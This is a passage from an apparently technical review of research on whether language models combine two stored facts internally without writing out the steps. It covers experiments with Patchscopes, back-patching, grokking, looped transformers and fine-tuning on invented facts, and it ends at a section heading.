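The evidence that failures happen because the bridge entity appears late is weaker. The entity appeared later in failures in four models, by three layers at most, and slightly earlier in the other two. The second column of results shows a larger difference. In five of the six models, information began moving to the last token earlier when the model failed. In Llama 3 8B, it first moved at layer 7.5 on average, while the bridge entity didn't appear until layer 11.9. The last token may therefore have received information about the song before the model had identified its performer.

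This comparison needs some caution. When the model's original answer was wrong, any change to it counted as a sign that information had moved, but a correct answer had to become wrong. Each average also leaves out cases where the event was never detected, so the columns don't all describe the same prompts.

Another result doesn't fit the simplest version of the account, in which the second lookup never happens. In 33% to 65% of the failures, Patchscopes found the right answer at the last token. The model may have found Yoko Ono and then given another answer. Or the state may have held only Lennon and the word "spouse", and the Patchscopes test may have done the second lookup by supplying the extra layers the model had lacked.

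### Sending a hidden state back down

Biran and colleagues used a method called back-patching to test directly whether the second lookup starts after the layers it needs. They run the prompt once and save one token's hidden state from a higher layer. They then run the same prompt again, replace that token's hidden state at a lower layer with the saved one, and let the pass continue. If the saved state represents Lennon and the link to Ono is in one of the layers it now goes through again, the model has another chance to retrieve Ono.

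For each failed prompt, they tried every pair of a higher and a lower layer and counted the prompt as repaired if any pair produced the right answer. Patching at the end of the description repaired between 32% of failures (Llama 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B). Patching at the last token repaired between 36% (Llama 2 13B) and 62% (Pythia 12B). In the Llama models, patching at the last token repaired more failures, which suggests that these models more often go wrong at the second lookup.

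The repairs are informative because back-patching adds nothing from outside. The weights and prompt stay the same, and the saved state comes from the model's own failed attempt. Researchers had previously improved two-hop answers by inserting a representation of the bridge entity, but they had to know who it was, whereas in back-patching the model has to find Lennon itself. When the patched model answers "Yoko Ono", both facts must have been in its weights, and the failed pass must have produced a state from which the model could still reach the answer.

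But the 66% figure counts a prompt as repaired if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each of 496 attempts had an independent 0.22% chance of producing the right answer, 66% of prompts would have at least one success. The attempts are not independent, and a random disturbance would rarely produce a name as specific as Yoko Ono, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the repairs. In Llama 2 13B, the patches that worked at the last token also mostly went from upper layers to lower ones, as the lateness account predicts.

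Still, someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which of the 496 replies to believe. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what this kind of patch could repair, and any one pair of layers may repair a much smaller proportion. A fairer way to estimate that proportion would be to choose one pair using half of the failures and count how many of the others it repaired. Biran and colleagues leave the choice of layers to future work and say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions. They recommend letting the model write out its steps if good answers are all that matters.

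The same lenient criterion applies to their finding that back-patching preserved every answer the model had already gotten right. A case counted if just one pair of layers preserved the answer, and moving a state down by a single layer may change very little.

Running through the lower layers a second time could also help for reasons unrelated to where the facts are stored. It gives the model more computation, which might strengthen an answer that was already forming. Back-patching is therefore good evidence that many failed passes contain enough information to reach the answer, but weaker evidence that the second fact was stored in a layer the model had already passed.

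One proposed remedy, an architectural change called back attention, lets lower layers attend to hidden states computed by higher layers. The model can then use a bridge entity found in a late layer to look up facts stored in earlier ones. It can learn during training which states to fetch, so nobody has to choose a pair of layers using the known answer. However, the higher layers must run before the lower layers can use their states, so part of the computation has to be repeated, as in looped models. Another approach, which Balesni and colleagues tried with invented facts, is to train the facts into suitable layers in the first place.

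### A two-hop circuit beside a shortcut

Finding a bridge entity inside a network doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran the strongest test of this dependence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, as it completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

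A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for the feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or the act of naming a capital. The researchers then traced how the features influenced one another on this prompt, and grouped those with similar meanings. "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" combined with "capital" to promote the output "Austin". The trace also contained a shortcut to the answer that bypassed Texas.

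The replacement only approximates Claude, so the researchers checked the result by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capital of another state. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "Texas" features were largely unaffected. The network therefore handled the two parts of the question separately, at least until it combined them to produce the answer.

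They then replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. They identified the California features from the same prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it suggested California, so the answer must have come from a lookup that used the substituted state.

The experiment shows that a production model can combine two facts in a single forward pass while also using a shortcut, so a right answer may be partly memorised and partly worked out. It doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers pushed the features well beyond their usual values. Some swaps to places other than US states needed a stronger push before the answer changed.

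The example is also a selected one. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming it is typical. Claude also answered this question correctly, so the experiment can't show why other two-hop questions fail.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

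In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that models look up a chain of facts in order, layer by layer. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions that require two, three or four facts. Like Biran and colleagues, they recorded the first layer at which each entity could be read. If every lookup depends on the one before, the first bridge entity should always appear in a lower layer than the final answer. In many cases the answer appeared first, which they called layer-order inversion.

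The table covers questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and whose first bridge entity and answer could both be read from its hidden states.

| Facts in the chain | Questions | Answer in a lower layer | Answer in the same or a lower layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| Three | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| Four | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

On average, though, the two-hop results agree with Biran and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. In GPT-J, they first appeared at layers 4.4 and 8.4. But the answer appeared before the bridge entity in more than a third of the individual questions, so Liu and colleagues' statement that they observe no inversion in two-hop questions is true only of the averages.

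For longer chains, the order of the averages depends on the model. With four facts, Llama 3's answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before its first bridge entity at 5.6. GPT-J's averages stayed in the expected order, with the first bridge entity at 5.4 and the answer at 9.5, but it answered only 42 of the four-fact questions correctly.

Some of the early answers may be artifacts of the method. States from the lowest layers give Patchscopes little information to decode, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the replies can contain common countries and cities that happen to match an entity in the question. To check this, they kept only the 10% of replies most similar to the question. The inversion in Llama 3's four-fact averages remained, but one version of this filter reduced the difference from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

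Others may be shortcuts. The model had stored every fact needed for the questions in the table, but for some of them the first entity and the answer may also have appeared together in its training data. Such a link could make the answer readable in a low layer before the model had found any bridge entity.

Liu and colleagues propose a broader explanation. As the last token gathers information from the whole question, the lower layers retrieve many associated facts at once, including some from the end of the chain. Deeper attention layers then select the relevant ones. On this view, the sequence from song to performer to spouse is only the most likely of several routes, and a weak early signal for the answer is somewhat like a hunch. A model fails when it retrieves too little of the later knowledge or when attention doesn't select that knowledge strongly enough.

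This also gives them another explanation for why back-patching works. Inserting a state from a higher layer into a lower one might make the right answer more likely to come up early, whether or not the model had found the bridge entity too late. The repairs that Biran and colleagues report fit either explanation.

To test whether the early signals matter, Liu and colleagues ran each question normally but replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from a run in which they had added noise to the subject's name. The more the probability of the right answer fell, the more the model had relied on that state. In GPT-J, low-layer states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and their effect grew with the length of the chain. In Llama 3 8B, the more capable model, the low-layer states at the last few tokens mattered much less than those at the subject.

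So the model with the clearest inversion also relied less on the early signal. An entity can be readable in a layer without having much effect on the reply, and this may often be true of Llama 3's early answers. They are evidence that something about the answer can appear before the bridge entity has formed, but poor evidence that the model usually reaches its answer through this early signal.

### What remains of the lateness account

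A hidden state can't go back to a layer it has passed. Layer-order inversion, where the answer appears at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, doesn't violate this constraint, because the model computed the early answer in a way that didn't need the bridge entity to form first.

Several studies also support the typical sequence for two-hop questions. Biran and colleagues found it in six models, and Liu and colleagues' averages for two facts are consistent with it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Over 100 two-hop questions, feed-forward layers mattered most in layers 0 to 10, where the first fact is probably retrieved, and a separate group became important around layers 17 to 22. The paper tentatively suggests that this second group helps combine the facts. In the trained model described in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is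 Not Enough*, the answer's probability began to rise after layer 5, but the logit lens can't show whether the upper layers look up a stored fact or only apply a learned mapping from the bridge entity to the answer.

Standard methods for editing a model's knowledge change a fact in the early layers, where the model finds it when answering single-hop questions. If the same fact comes second in a two-hop question, the model may look for it in higher layers, where the edit might have no effect.

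The idea that the layers follow the chain of facts strictly in order has not held up. Biran and colleagues tested only two facts, so applying it to three or four was always an extrapolation. Even with two, individual questions vary too much for a fixed schedule.

Lateness also hasn't been shown to be the main cause of failure. The bridge entity appeared hardly any later in failed cases than in successful ones, and back-patching left between a third and two thirds of failures unrepaired at each token, even with the best pair of layers. Lateness doesn't explain why years are so much worse than countries as bridge entities. Facts that start from a year might sit in lower layers than facts that start from a country, or the model might have few usable facts that start from a year. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two possibilities.

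## Whether longer training teaches a model to combine facts

If a model can't answer a two-hop question because the second fact is stored in too early a layer, longer training might help by storing another copy in a later layer. Wang, Yue and colleagues found in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) that this happens in small transformers, but only after very long training and only for some facts.

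### Learning to combine long after memorising

Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave each entity 20 of the relations and linked each one to a randomly chosen entity, which made 40,000 facts. The models were trained on every fact individually and on two-hop examples, which gave an entity and two relations and required the final entity without stating the intermediate one, as in "Barack's wife is born in 1964". The two-hop examples used only 95% of the facts. These 38,000 facts are called "practised" here, and the other 2,000, which the models saw only individually, are called "unpractised".

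In their main run, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer model on data that included 273,600 of the roughly 722,000 two-step chains made entirely of practised facts, or 7.2 chains for every practised fact. They tested it on chains it had not seen. After about 14,000 steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right but had never scored above 9.2% on the test. They kept training for about 50 times as long, and the test score rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and they first saw it in small algorithmic tasks.

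After two million training steps, the model still could not combine facts that it had not practised combining. It could recall each fact on its own, but its accuracy on chains of two such facts was zero.

How quickly the model grokked depended on the ratio of combined examples to single facts. With 18 examples per practised fact, it scored 96.7% on unseen chains before it had finished learning the training data. This score is less impressive given that the training data at this ratio already contained about 95% of the possible chains. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not change the pattern. Larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

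Names made of two tokens slowed grokking but did not prevent it. In Wang and Sun's experiments on reversal, similar names had reduced an ordinary transformer's accuracy to zero.

### Why only practised facts get a second copy

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to examine the model at several stages of training. After grokking, layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and form the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The layers above then look up the second fact.

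Before grokking, the logit lens could already detect the bridge entity at layer 5, but replacing the hidden state there had little effect on the answer. The model had apparently memorised each training chain as a unit rather than using the bridge entity to reach the answer.

The model may later switch to looking facts up because this takes less storage. Memorising everything requires storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 chains, or 313,600 items. Looking up both facts requires 40,000 facts in the lower layers and at most 38,000 copies in the upper layers, or at most 78,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay steadily shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that takes less storage. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay sped up grokking.

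The count also fits the effect of the ratio of examples to facts. With 18 examples per fact, memorising would take 724,000 items, while looking facts up would still take 78,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so the proportion between them stays the same.

No training example requires an unpractised fact as its second step, so training does not lead the model to store a copy of that fact in its upper layers. The lateness problem therefore also occurs in a model whose training data we know completely.

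A task that doesn't require retrieving one fact before another supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues taught models 20 attributes, such as age, of 1,000 entities, and trained them to compare two entities. They left a tenth of the facts out of the training comparisons. The models again learned the skill only after long training, but this time they could also apply it to the facts that had been left out. Neither entity's age depends on the other's, so the lower layers can retrieve both at once and the upper layers only have to compare them, which means the model needs only one copy of each fact.

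In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' attributes, and the model had to infer them from comparisons with other entities. A grokked transformer got 99.3% of the questions right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, got at most 37.3%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Those two models are long outdated, and neither had trained on the task. The more lasting result is that the small transformer had worked out most of the missing attributes, though it was never trained to state them.

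### A fact needs practice in second place

In Wang and colleagues' test of composition, either both facts in a chain were practised or neither was. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested chains with one practised fact and one unpractised fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats this test on an 8-layer model, with the same numbers of entities, relations and facts as Wang and colleagues used. The table gives that model's results after 3.5 million training steps.

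| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near zero |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near zero |

Ye and colleagues describe three stages of learning. The model first memorises its training data, then learns to answer new chains of practised facts, and finally learns to answer chains that start with an unpractised fact, though it never learns to answer chains that end with one.

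To find out what training a model needs before it can combine a fact with others, researchers removed certain facts from second place in the training chains. The model then failed on new questions that required those facts in second place, although it could still use them in first place. The model also learned to use a fact in second place sooner when the fact appeared there more often in training.

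They also trained a model only on chains, without stating any of the single facts, and it still learned to answer new chains, though more slowly. Training these small models on two facts separately is therefore neither enough for them to combine the facts nor strictly necessary.

A model can represent the bridge entity internally and still fail to combine facts. In the memorising stage, the logit lens detected the bridge entity at layer 5 in 92.1% of cases when it came from a practised fact, yet the model could answer almost no new chains.

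The model represented each entity more consistently as training went on. Several facts can lead to Hay, who might be Russ's spouse and someone else's teacher. At first, the hidden state for Hay depended heavily on which fact had led there, but with more training these states became alike.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tests whether this matters for the answer. The researchers took a chain from the training data and replaced the bridge entity's layer-5 state with a state for the same entity from a different single fact. If the two states are interchangeable, the model should still give the right answer. Early in training, it rarely did. States from practised facts became interchangeable first, as accuracy rose on new chains of practised facts. States from unpractised facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy rose on chains that began with an unpractised fact. Replacing the state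 with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model's answer did depend on the state.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the third stage appeared when 20% of the facts were unpractised, but not when 50% or 70% were.

### What the upper layers learn from single facts

Training a model many times on "Hay's birthplace is Showing" does not prepare its upper layers to retrieve this fact as the second step of a two-hop question. When the model processes "Hay" and "birthplace", its lower layers already retrieve Showing, so the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers would have to retrieve Showing from a hidden state for Hay, which they have never done for this fact.

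*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports two tests of this. The first used a single matrix, a linear transformation, to predict the final hidden state from the layer-5 state. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions, as one would expect if the upper layers still had to bring in the bridge entity and look something up.

They then blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For a single fact, they stopped the relation's position from attending to the entity. This badly hurt performance when done in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. For a two-hop question, they stopped the last position from attending to the position that held the bridge entity. Blocking the lower layers made almost no difference here, but blocking layers 6 to 8 brought accuracy close to zero. The blocking test is better evidence than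 the first test, which only measures how complicated the layers' work is, because it locates the layers where the model depends on the information.

Wang and colleagues say that the upper layers lack the facts that the model hasn't practised combining. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* says that these layers have learned to translate answers rather than look them up. The two explanations may describe the same thing, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

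### Teaching the upper layers, or using the lower ones twice

The first repair in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trains the upper layers on the unpractised facts. After ordinary training, the researchers fed hidden states instead of words into layers 6 to 8. For the fact about Hay's birthplace, they would input the layer-5 state that Hay has as a bridge entity and the layer-5 state for "birthplace", and train the layers above to output Showing. They alternated this with ordinary training so that the model would keep its existing skills.

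Accuracy rose substantially on the chains that had failed before, though the model had seen no two-hop examples with the unpractised facts. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run. So the upper layers can hold the missing facts. But the method presents each fact in the form it takes as a second step, much as some remedies for the reversal curse add the missing direction to the training text. The model gains a second copy of the fact but still can't use the first one in a new place.

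The second repair, looping, does not need the second record. The lower four layers and the upper four share one set of weights, so every input goes through the same four layers twice, and a fact stored in them is available both times. Wang and colleagues had already tried this, and their looped model learned to combine unpractised facts, though much more slowly than practised ones. The table gives the accuracy of the looped models in the later study.

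| Model and data | Both facts practised | Only first unpractised | Only second unpractised | Both unpractised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

These are large improvements on scores near zero. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because an appendix to the same paper gives the looped model's score on invented chains with two unpractised facts as 60%, not 84%.

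Sharing weights seems to work because it makes a bridge entity look like an ordinary input, so the layers can process it as they learned to process a name. The researchers compared the state of a bridge entity, such as Hay, at layer 5 with the state that its name produces at layer 1. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was −0.003 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model.

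Simply storing every fact in both halves of the network works less well. When the researchers kept the weights separate and gave the upper half extra training on all the single facts, the model answered nearly all the chains in which only the second fact was unpractised. But it got only about 4% right when both facts were unpractised, and its accuracy when only the first was unpractised fell from over 80% to about 6%. Training the two halves separately on the single facts raised accuracy to 15% when both facts were unpractised and to 25% when only the first was.

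The "real facts" in the table come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts, but the researchers selected a dense part of it around 100 well-connected people and trained their models from scratch. This let them include 7.2 chains for every practised fact. They report that the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions, yield a ratio of only about 0.5. An earlier project had to add facts to raise this ratio to 6.25. Its model then learned to answer new chains of practised facts but still failed when both facts were unpractised.

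*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also attributes to Wang and colleagues a threshold ratio of about 5.4, below which grokking does not occur. Wang and colleagues report only that a higher ratio speeds up grokking, so 5.4 is not an established minimum.

For accuracy alone, training a model to write out the bridge entity works better than looping. The paper cites earlier work in which this raised accuracy to nearly 100%, even when both facts were unpractised.

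### An identity bridge for two-hop questions

Another way to make a bridge entity resemble an ordinary input is to add the identity statements that helped Ma and colleagues' model reverse facts. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such statements can also enable two-hop reasoning in a simplified transformer. The model answers the two-hop questions perfectly at some point in training if the statements are included, but can never do so without them, even after it has learned the single facts.

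A table like the earlier one for Alice and Bob gives an idea of why:

| Current entity | Answer: Hay | Answer: Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Russ | 1 | g |
| Hay | 1 | 1 |

The two facts give the scores for Hay in Russ's row and Showing in Hay's row, and the identity statement "Hay is Hay" gives the score for Hay in Hay's row. As with Alice and Bob, training that favours the smallest nuclear norm will then set the missing score g to 1, which links Russ to Showing. Without the identity statement, g stays at 0.

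*Feature Resemblance* describes a similar effect, though its proof does not rely on the nuclear norm. Identity statements align the model's internal vectors for the first entity and the bridge entity, so what the model has learned about the bridge entity carries over to the first. Without these statements, the vectors stay almost at right angles.

The statements are necessary only in this simplified setting. Wang and colleagues' models learned to combine practised facts without them, because their training data included two-hop examples. The proof usefully shows how a model could combine two facts without such examples, but it is weak evidence about large language models. Even for reversal, Ma and colleagues' method worked much less well when names had several tokens.

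### The cost of longer chains

Chains of three or four facts require far more training examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset had 500 entities in five levels of 100, and 20 relations, each linking an entity to one in the next level up. Every question started with an entity in the lowest level.

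The researchers began with 20,000 training questions that each required combining two facts, which was enough for the model to answer new ones with almost perfect accuracy. For questions that required more facts, they tried fixed multiples of this number, up to 100 times, until the model got more than 80% of new questions right.

| Facts in the chain | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of possible questions |
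|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Three | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Four | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The model could generalise from a smaller share of the possible questions as chains grew longer. But each added fact multiplied the number of possible questions by twenty, so the model still needed ten times as many examples.

The increase comes from the number of ways to combine relations, not from the extra facts themselves. Yao and colleagues showed this by allowing only one relation in each of the first two steps of a four-fact question. This left 40,000 possible questions, the same number as with two facts, and the model then needed only 20,000 training questions.

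When the model trained on two-fact questions first and longer ones were added in stages, it needed 40,000 three-fact questions instead of 200,000, and 100,000 four-fact questions instead of two million. Mixing all the lengths from the start brought only modest gains. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) treats chains of facts longer than any in the training data as a separate problem from new combinations of facts.

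Longer chains also need more layers. In the four-fact model, the first bridge entity mattered most in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in higher layers. This order is much stricter than the one Liu and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. The difference may arise because the invented data gave the model few shortcuts, though no experiment has tested this.

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers:

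L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

L is the number of layers, k the number of facts in the chain, p the number of bits used for each value, d the length of a hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that where the model attends does not depend on the entity in the question, and it concerns the worst possible set of relations. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the chain, but it is extremely loose. For a model like theirs at 16-bit precision, the denominator is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12, or about 1.18 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million facts. The order of lookups inside the trained model is better evidence that depth matters in practice.

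### A trillion tokens of ordinary text

None of the models discussed so far learned from ordinary text at close to the scale of a commercial model. Allen-Zhu comes closer in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2025), with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Sixteen were transformers, and the rest used alternatives to attention that need less compute.

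His two-hop test puts all the facts in the prompt, so the model must combine them but need not recall them from its weights. Three sentences give three people's birth years. Three more each name another person who was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

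Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored more than five points above chance, and they scored about 50%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't solve a question, they solved about a quarter of the questions. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text between the sentences removed most of this advantage. All the models tested without background text could repeat a stated birth year at least 99.1% of the time, so they had no trouble with a single step.

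These models often failed to combine facts that were in their prompts, so storing facts in the wrong layers can't be the whole problem. But transformers may still be able to learn the skill from pretraining. The models in *ImplicitHop* combined every two-fact chain in their prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 times as much text as Allen-Zhu's models of the same size. The two tests also used different sentences. Allen-Zhu's result does show that a model can train on a trillion tokens, do well on standard benchmarks and still be poor at combining facts in a very simple way.

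Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples to the training text from early on. He did not test this advice in his 64 runs, but it is plausible because Yao and colleagues got gains by starting with short chains.

### What more training buys

More training to close the gap could mean more steps, more examples that combine facts, or a wider range of facts in those examples. The experimental results differ for each.

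A model that has memorised chains of facts can learn to combine facts more generally if it trains longer on the same data, but only facts that the data already shows in combination. For other facts, even two million training steps didn't help. Models learn the skill sooner when the data contains more combined examples, and longer chains require a very large number of them. Extra chains about one set of facts don't teach a model to use a different fact as the second step.

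Whether longer training teaches a model to combine facts depends on which facts the training examples cover. Suppose two datasets each contain 273,600 chains built from Wang and colleagues' 38,000 practised facts, so the ratio of chains to facts is the same. In the first, every fact comes second about seven times. In the second, a tenth of the facts come second 72 times each and the rest never do. Ye and colleagues' findings imply that a model trained on the second dataset would be unable to use those remaining facts as a second step, however long the training went on.

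Pretraining on more text changes all of these quantities at once, so its effect is hard to predict from the small experiments. Ye and colleagues call their findings preliminary guidance for large models. The findings suggest one reason why models combine facts through countries so much better than through years. Ordinary text may give models more practice at using facts about countries as the second of the two facts, though nobody has checked this against a real training set.

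New facts are particularly hard for a model to combine with others. When a company appoints a chief executive, the first reports mostly state only that fact. A model trained on those reports might be able to name the new chief executive when asked directly, but fail when the question identifies the company only by one of its products.

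## Whether fine-tuned facts can be combined

Fine-tuning can teach a model that a company has a new chief executive, but to make full use of this fact the model has to combine it with others. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) concluded in *The Two-Hop Curse* that models can't combine two facts learned from separate documents without writing out the steps, and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation of language models. In 2025 they retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and added an experiment in which a model did combine such facts without writing out the steps.

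### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the 693 pairs of facts about people such as Russ and Hay. The training data presented each fact as a question and answer in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with the steps written out, in 30 wordings each. This made 68,580 examples (693 × 2 × 30 plus 450 × 2 × 30). The researchers kept the two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs for the test.

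The models' direct answers to these questions were no better than chance. The researchers let Llama and Qwen choose only among the answers in the test, so confusion about the format can't explain their results. When the researchers left the examples with written steps out of Llama's training data, its answers with written steps got worse, but its direct answers stayed at chance.

The design did little to favour a general method over memorisation. In the small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained, looking up both facts took far less storage than memorising every chain, which probably explains why the models eventually switched to it. Here, both methods require storing 1,350 items for the 450 practice pairs. Memorising takes 900 single facts and 450 chains, while looking up both facts takes the same 900 facts and a second copy of 450 of them in the upper layers.

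The models also made only one pass through the data, and the facts about the 243 test pairs never appeared in a two-hop example. Wang and colleagues' models failed to combine such facts even after two million training steps. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their data may have contained too few two-hop examples for each single fact, but add that ordinary pretraining text may also contain too few.

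*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this view of the extra storage needed. It measures how much information small models can hold, and the results suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it can write out the steps. With some datasets, very small models got stuck memorising each answer separately, even though they would have done better by combining facts.

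### Putting the facts in the right layers

Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact of each pair into lower layers than the second, so that the models could retrieve the two facts in order. The models' direct answers stayed at chance, which suggests that storing the second fact in too low a layer is not the only obstacle to combining them.

They also tried to make the model identify the bridge entity. They added a second term to the training loss:

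L = L(text) + c × L(bridge)

L(text) is the usual next-token prediction loss, and c sets the weight of the new term, L(bridge). Neither of the two versions of L(bridge) helped. The first was high when the logit lens, applied to a middle layer, gave "Hay" a low probability. The second was high when the hidden state pointed in a different direction from the input embedding of "Hay".

This attempt provides little evidence about what a model could do with a bridge entity once it represented one. L(bridge) fell to its minimum on the training questions, but on new questions the hidden states matched the right person barely better than chance. The models had apparently memorised which name to represent for each training question. Balesni and colleagues add that their extra term rewarded the model for representing Hay, but not for using that representation to look up a birthplace.

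The experiment with ordered layers is more informative. Correcting the layer order made no difference, which is good evidence that layer order isn't the whole cause of the failure. Layer order could still matter, because if a model faces two obstacles, removing one won't help while the other remains.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the other obstacle might be a mismatch between the hidden states a model learns to produce and those it learns to start from. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce a hidden state that makes "Hay" the likely next token. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to start from the state that the written name "Hay" produces. To say directly where Russ's spouse was born, it has to start from the first state instead, and nothing in the training has made the two states alike. If the model writes "Hay" first, it avoids the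 problem because it reads the name as an input in the next pass.

The hypothesis from Balesni and colleagues resembles Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse, in which a model doesn't link a person it produces to the same person in its input. It also fits the success of the repair in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, which trained the upper layers on the bridge entity in the form it takes in a two-hop question. But Balesni and colleagues describe the hypothesis as speculation, and they didn't compare the two states of "Hay" inside their models.

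### Facts that share a document

In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues put the two facts side by side in the same training document, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Llama 3 8B then answered new two-hop questions directly at a rate above chance. It also did better than chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples.

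The two facts didn't have to be next to each other for the model to combine them. Accuracy was about the same when the document also mentioned that Russ loved bouldering, that Hay was slightly taller and that they often went climbing together. But it fell when facts about other couples came between the two. It stayed above chance with three other couples and fell to chance with ten.

The success with shared documents may not involve combining facts. When the model learns to predict "Showing", both "Russ" and "Hay" have already appeared in the document, so it can link Russ directly to Showing. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. If they are right, the result is a shortcut of the kind their invented facts were meant to exclude. Someone who wants a model to answer a particular two-hop question could still put both facts in one document, but they would have to know in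 advance which facts belong together.

### One invented fact and one real one

An experiment with real bridge entities changed the conclusion. It used Llama 3 8B and 17 small datasets, each with about 20 invented facts. One question asked who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language. The bridge entity was Scala, and the answer was Martin Odersky.

Across 63 types of question, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. If it knew both facts behind every question it got right, it combined about 31% of the pairs it knew (20 ÷ 65), a compositionality gap of about 69%. This estimate is rough because results varied greatly between types of question.

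Even so, 20% is far more than the model scored with two invented facts. It can't have relied on seeing the facts together in pretraining, because no document links Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to Martin Odersky. In the first version of the paper, Balesni and colleagues speculated that models answer two-hop questions about real facts only when the facts appeared together in pretraining.

The two experiments also differed in training. The one with real facts used a single wording of each invented fact and 20 passes at a low learning rate, while the other used 30 wordings and one pass. Balesni and colleagues report that these differences did not account for the result in preliminary tests. Varied wording therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for combining facts.

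Familiarity with the bridge entity is a more promising explanation. The model was trained on many texts about Scala, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as its subject, so it may have come to represent Scala similarly in both roles, whereas it learned about Hay from two facts. The researchers also chose single-token names, so "Hay" and "Showing" are ordinary English words, and the model has to learn a person and a city on top of the meanings it already associates with them.

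Another possible explanation is that pretraining text required the fact about Scala's creator as the second step of other inferences, which would have given the model a usable copy in its upper layers. Putting the invented fact second could distinguish between these explanations. The model should fail if it first needs training on inferences that use that particular fact as the second step.

### Where a new fact has to be stored

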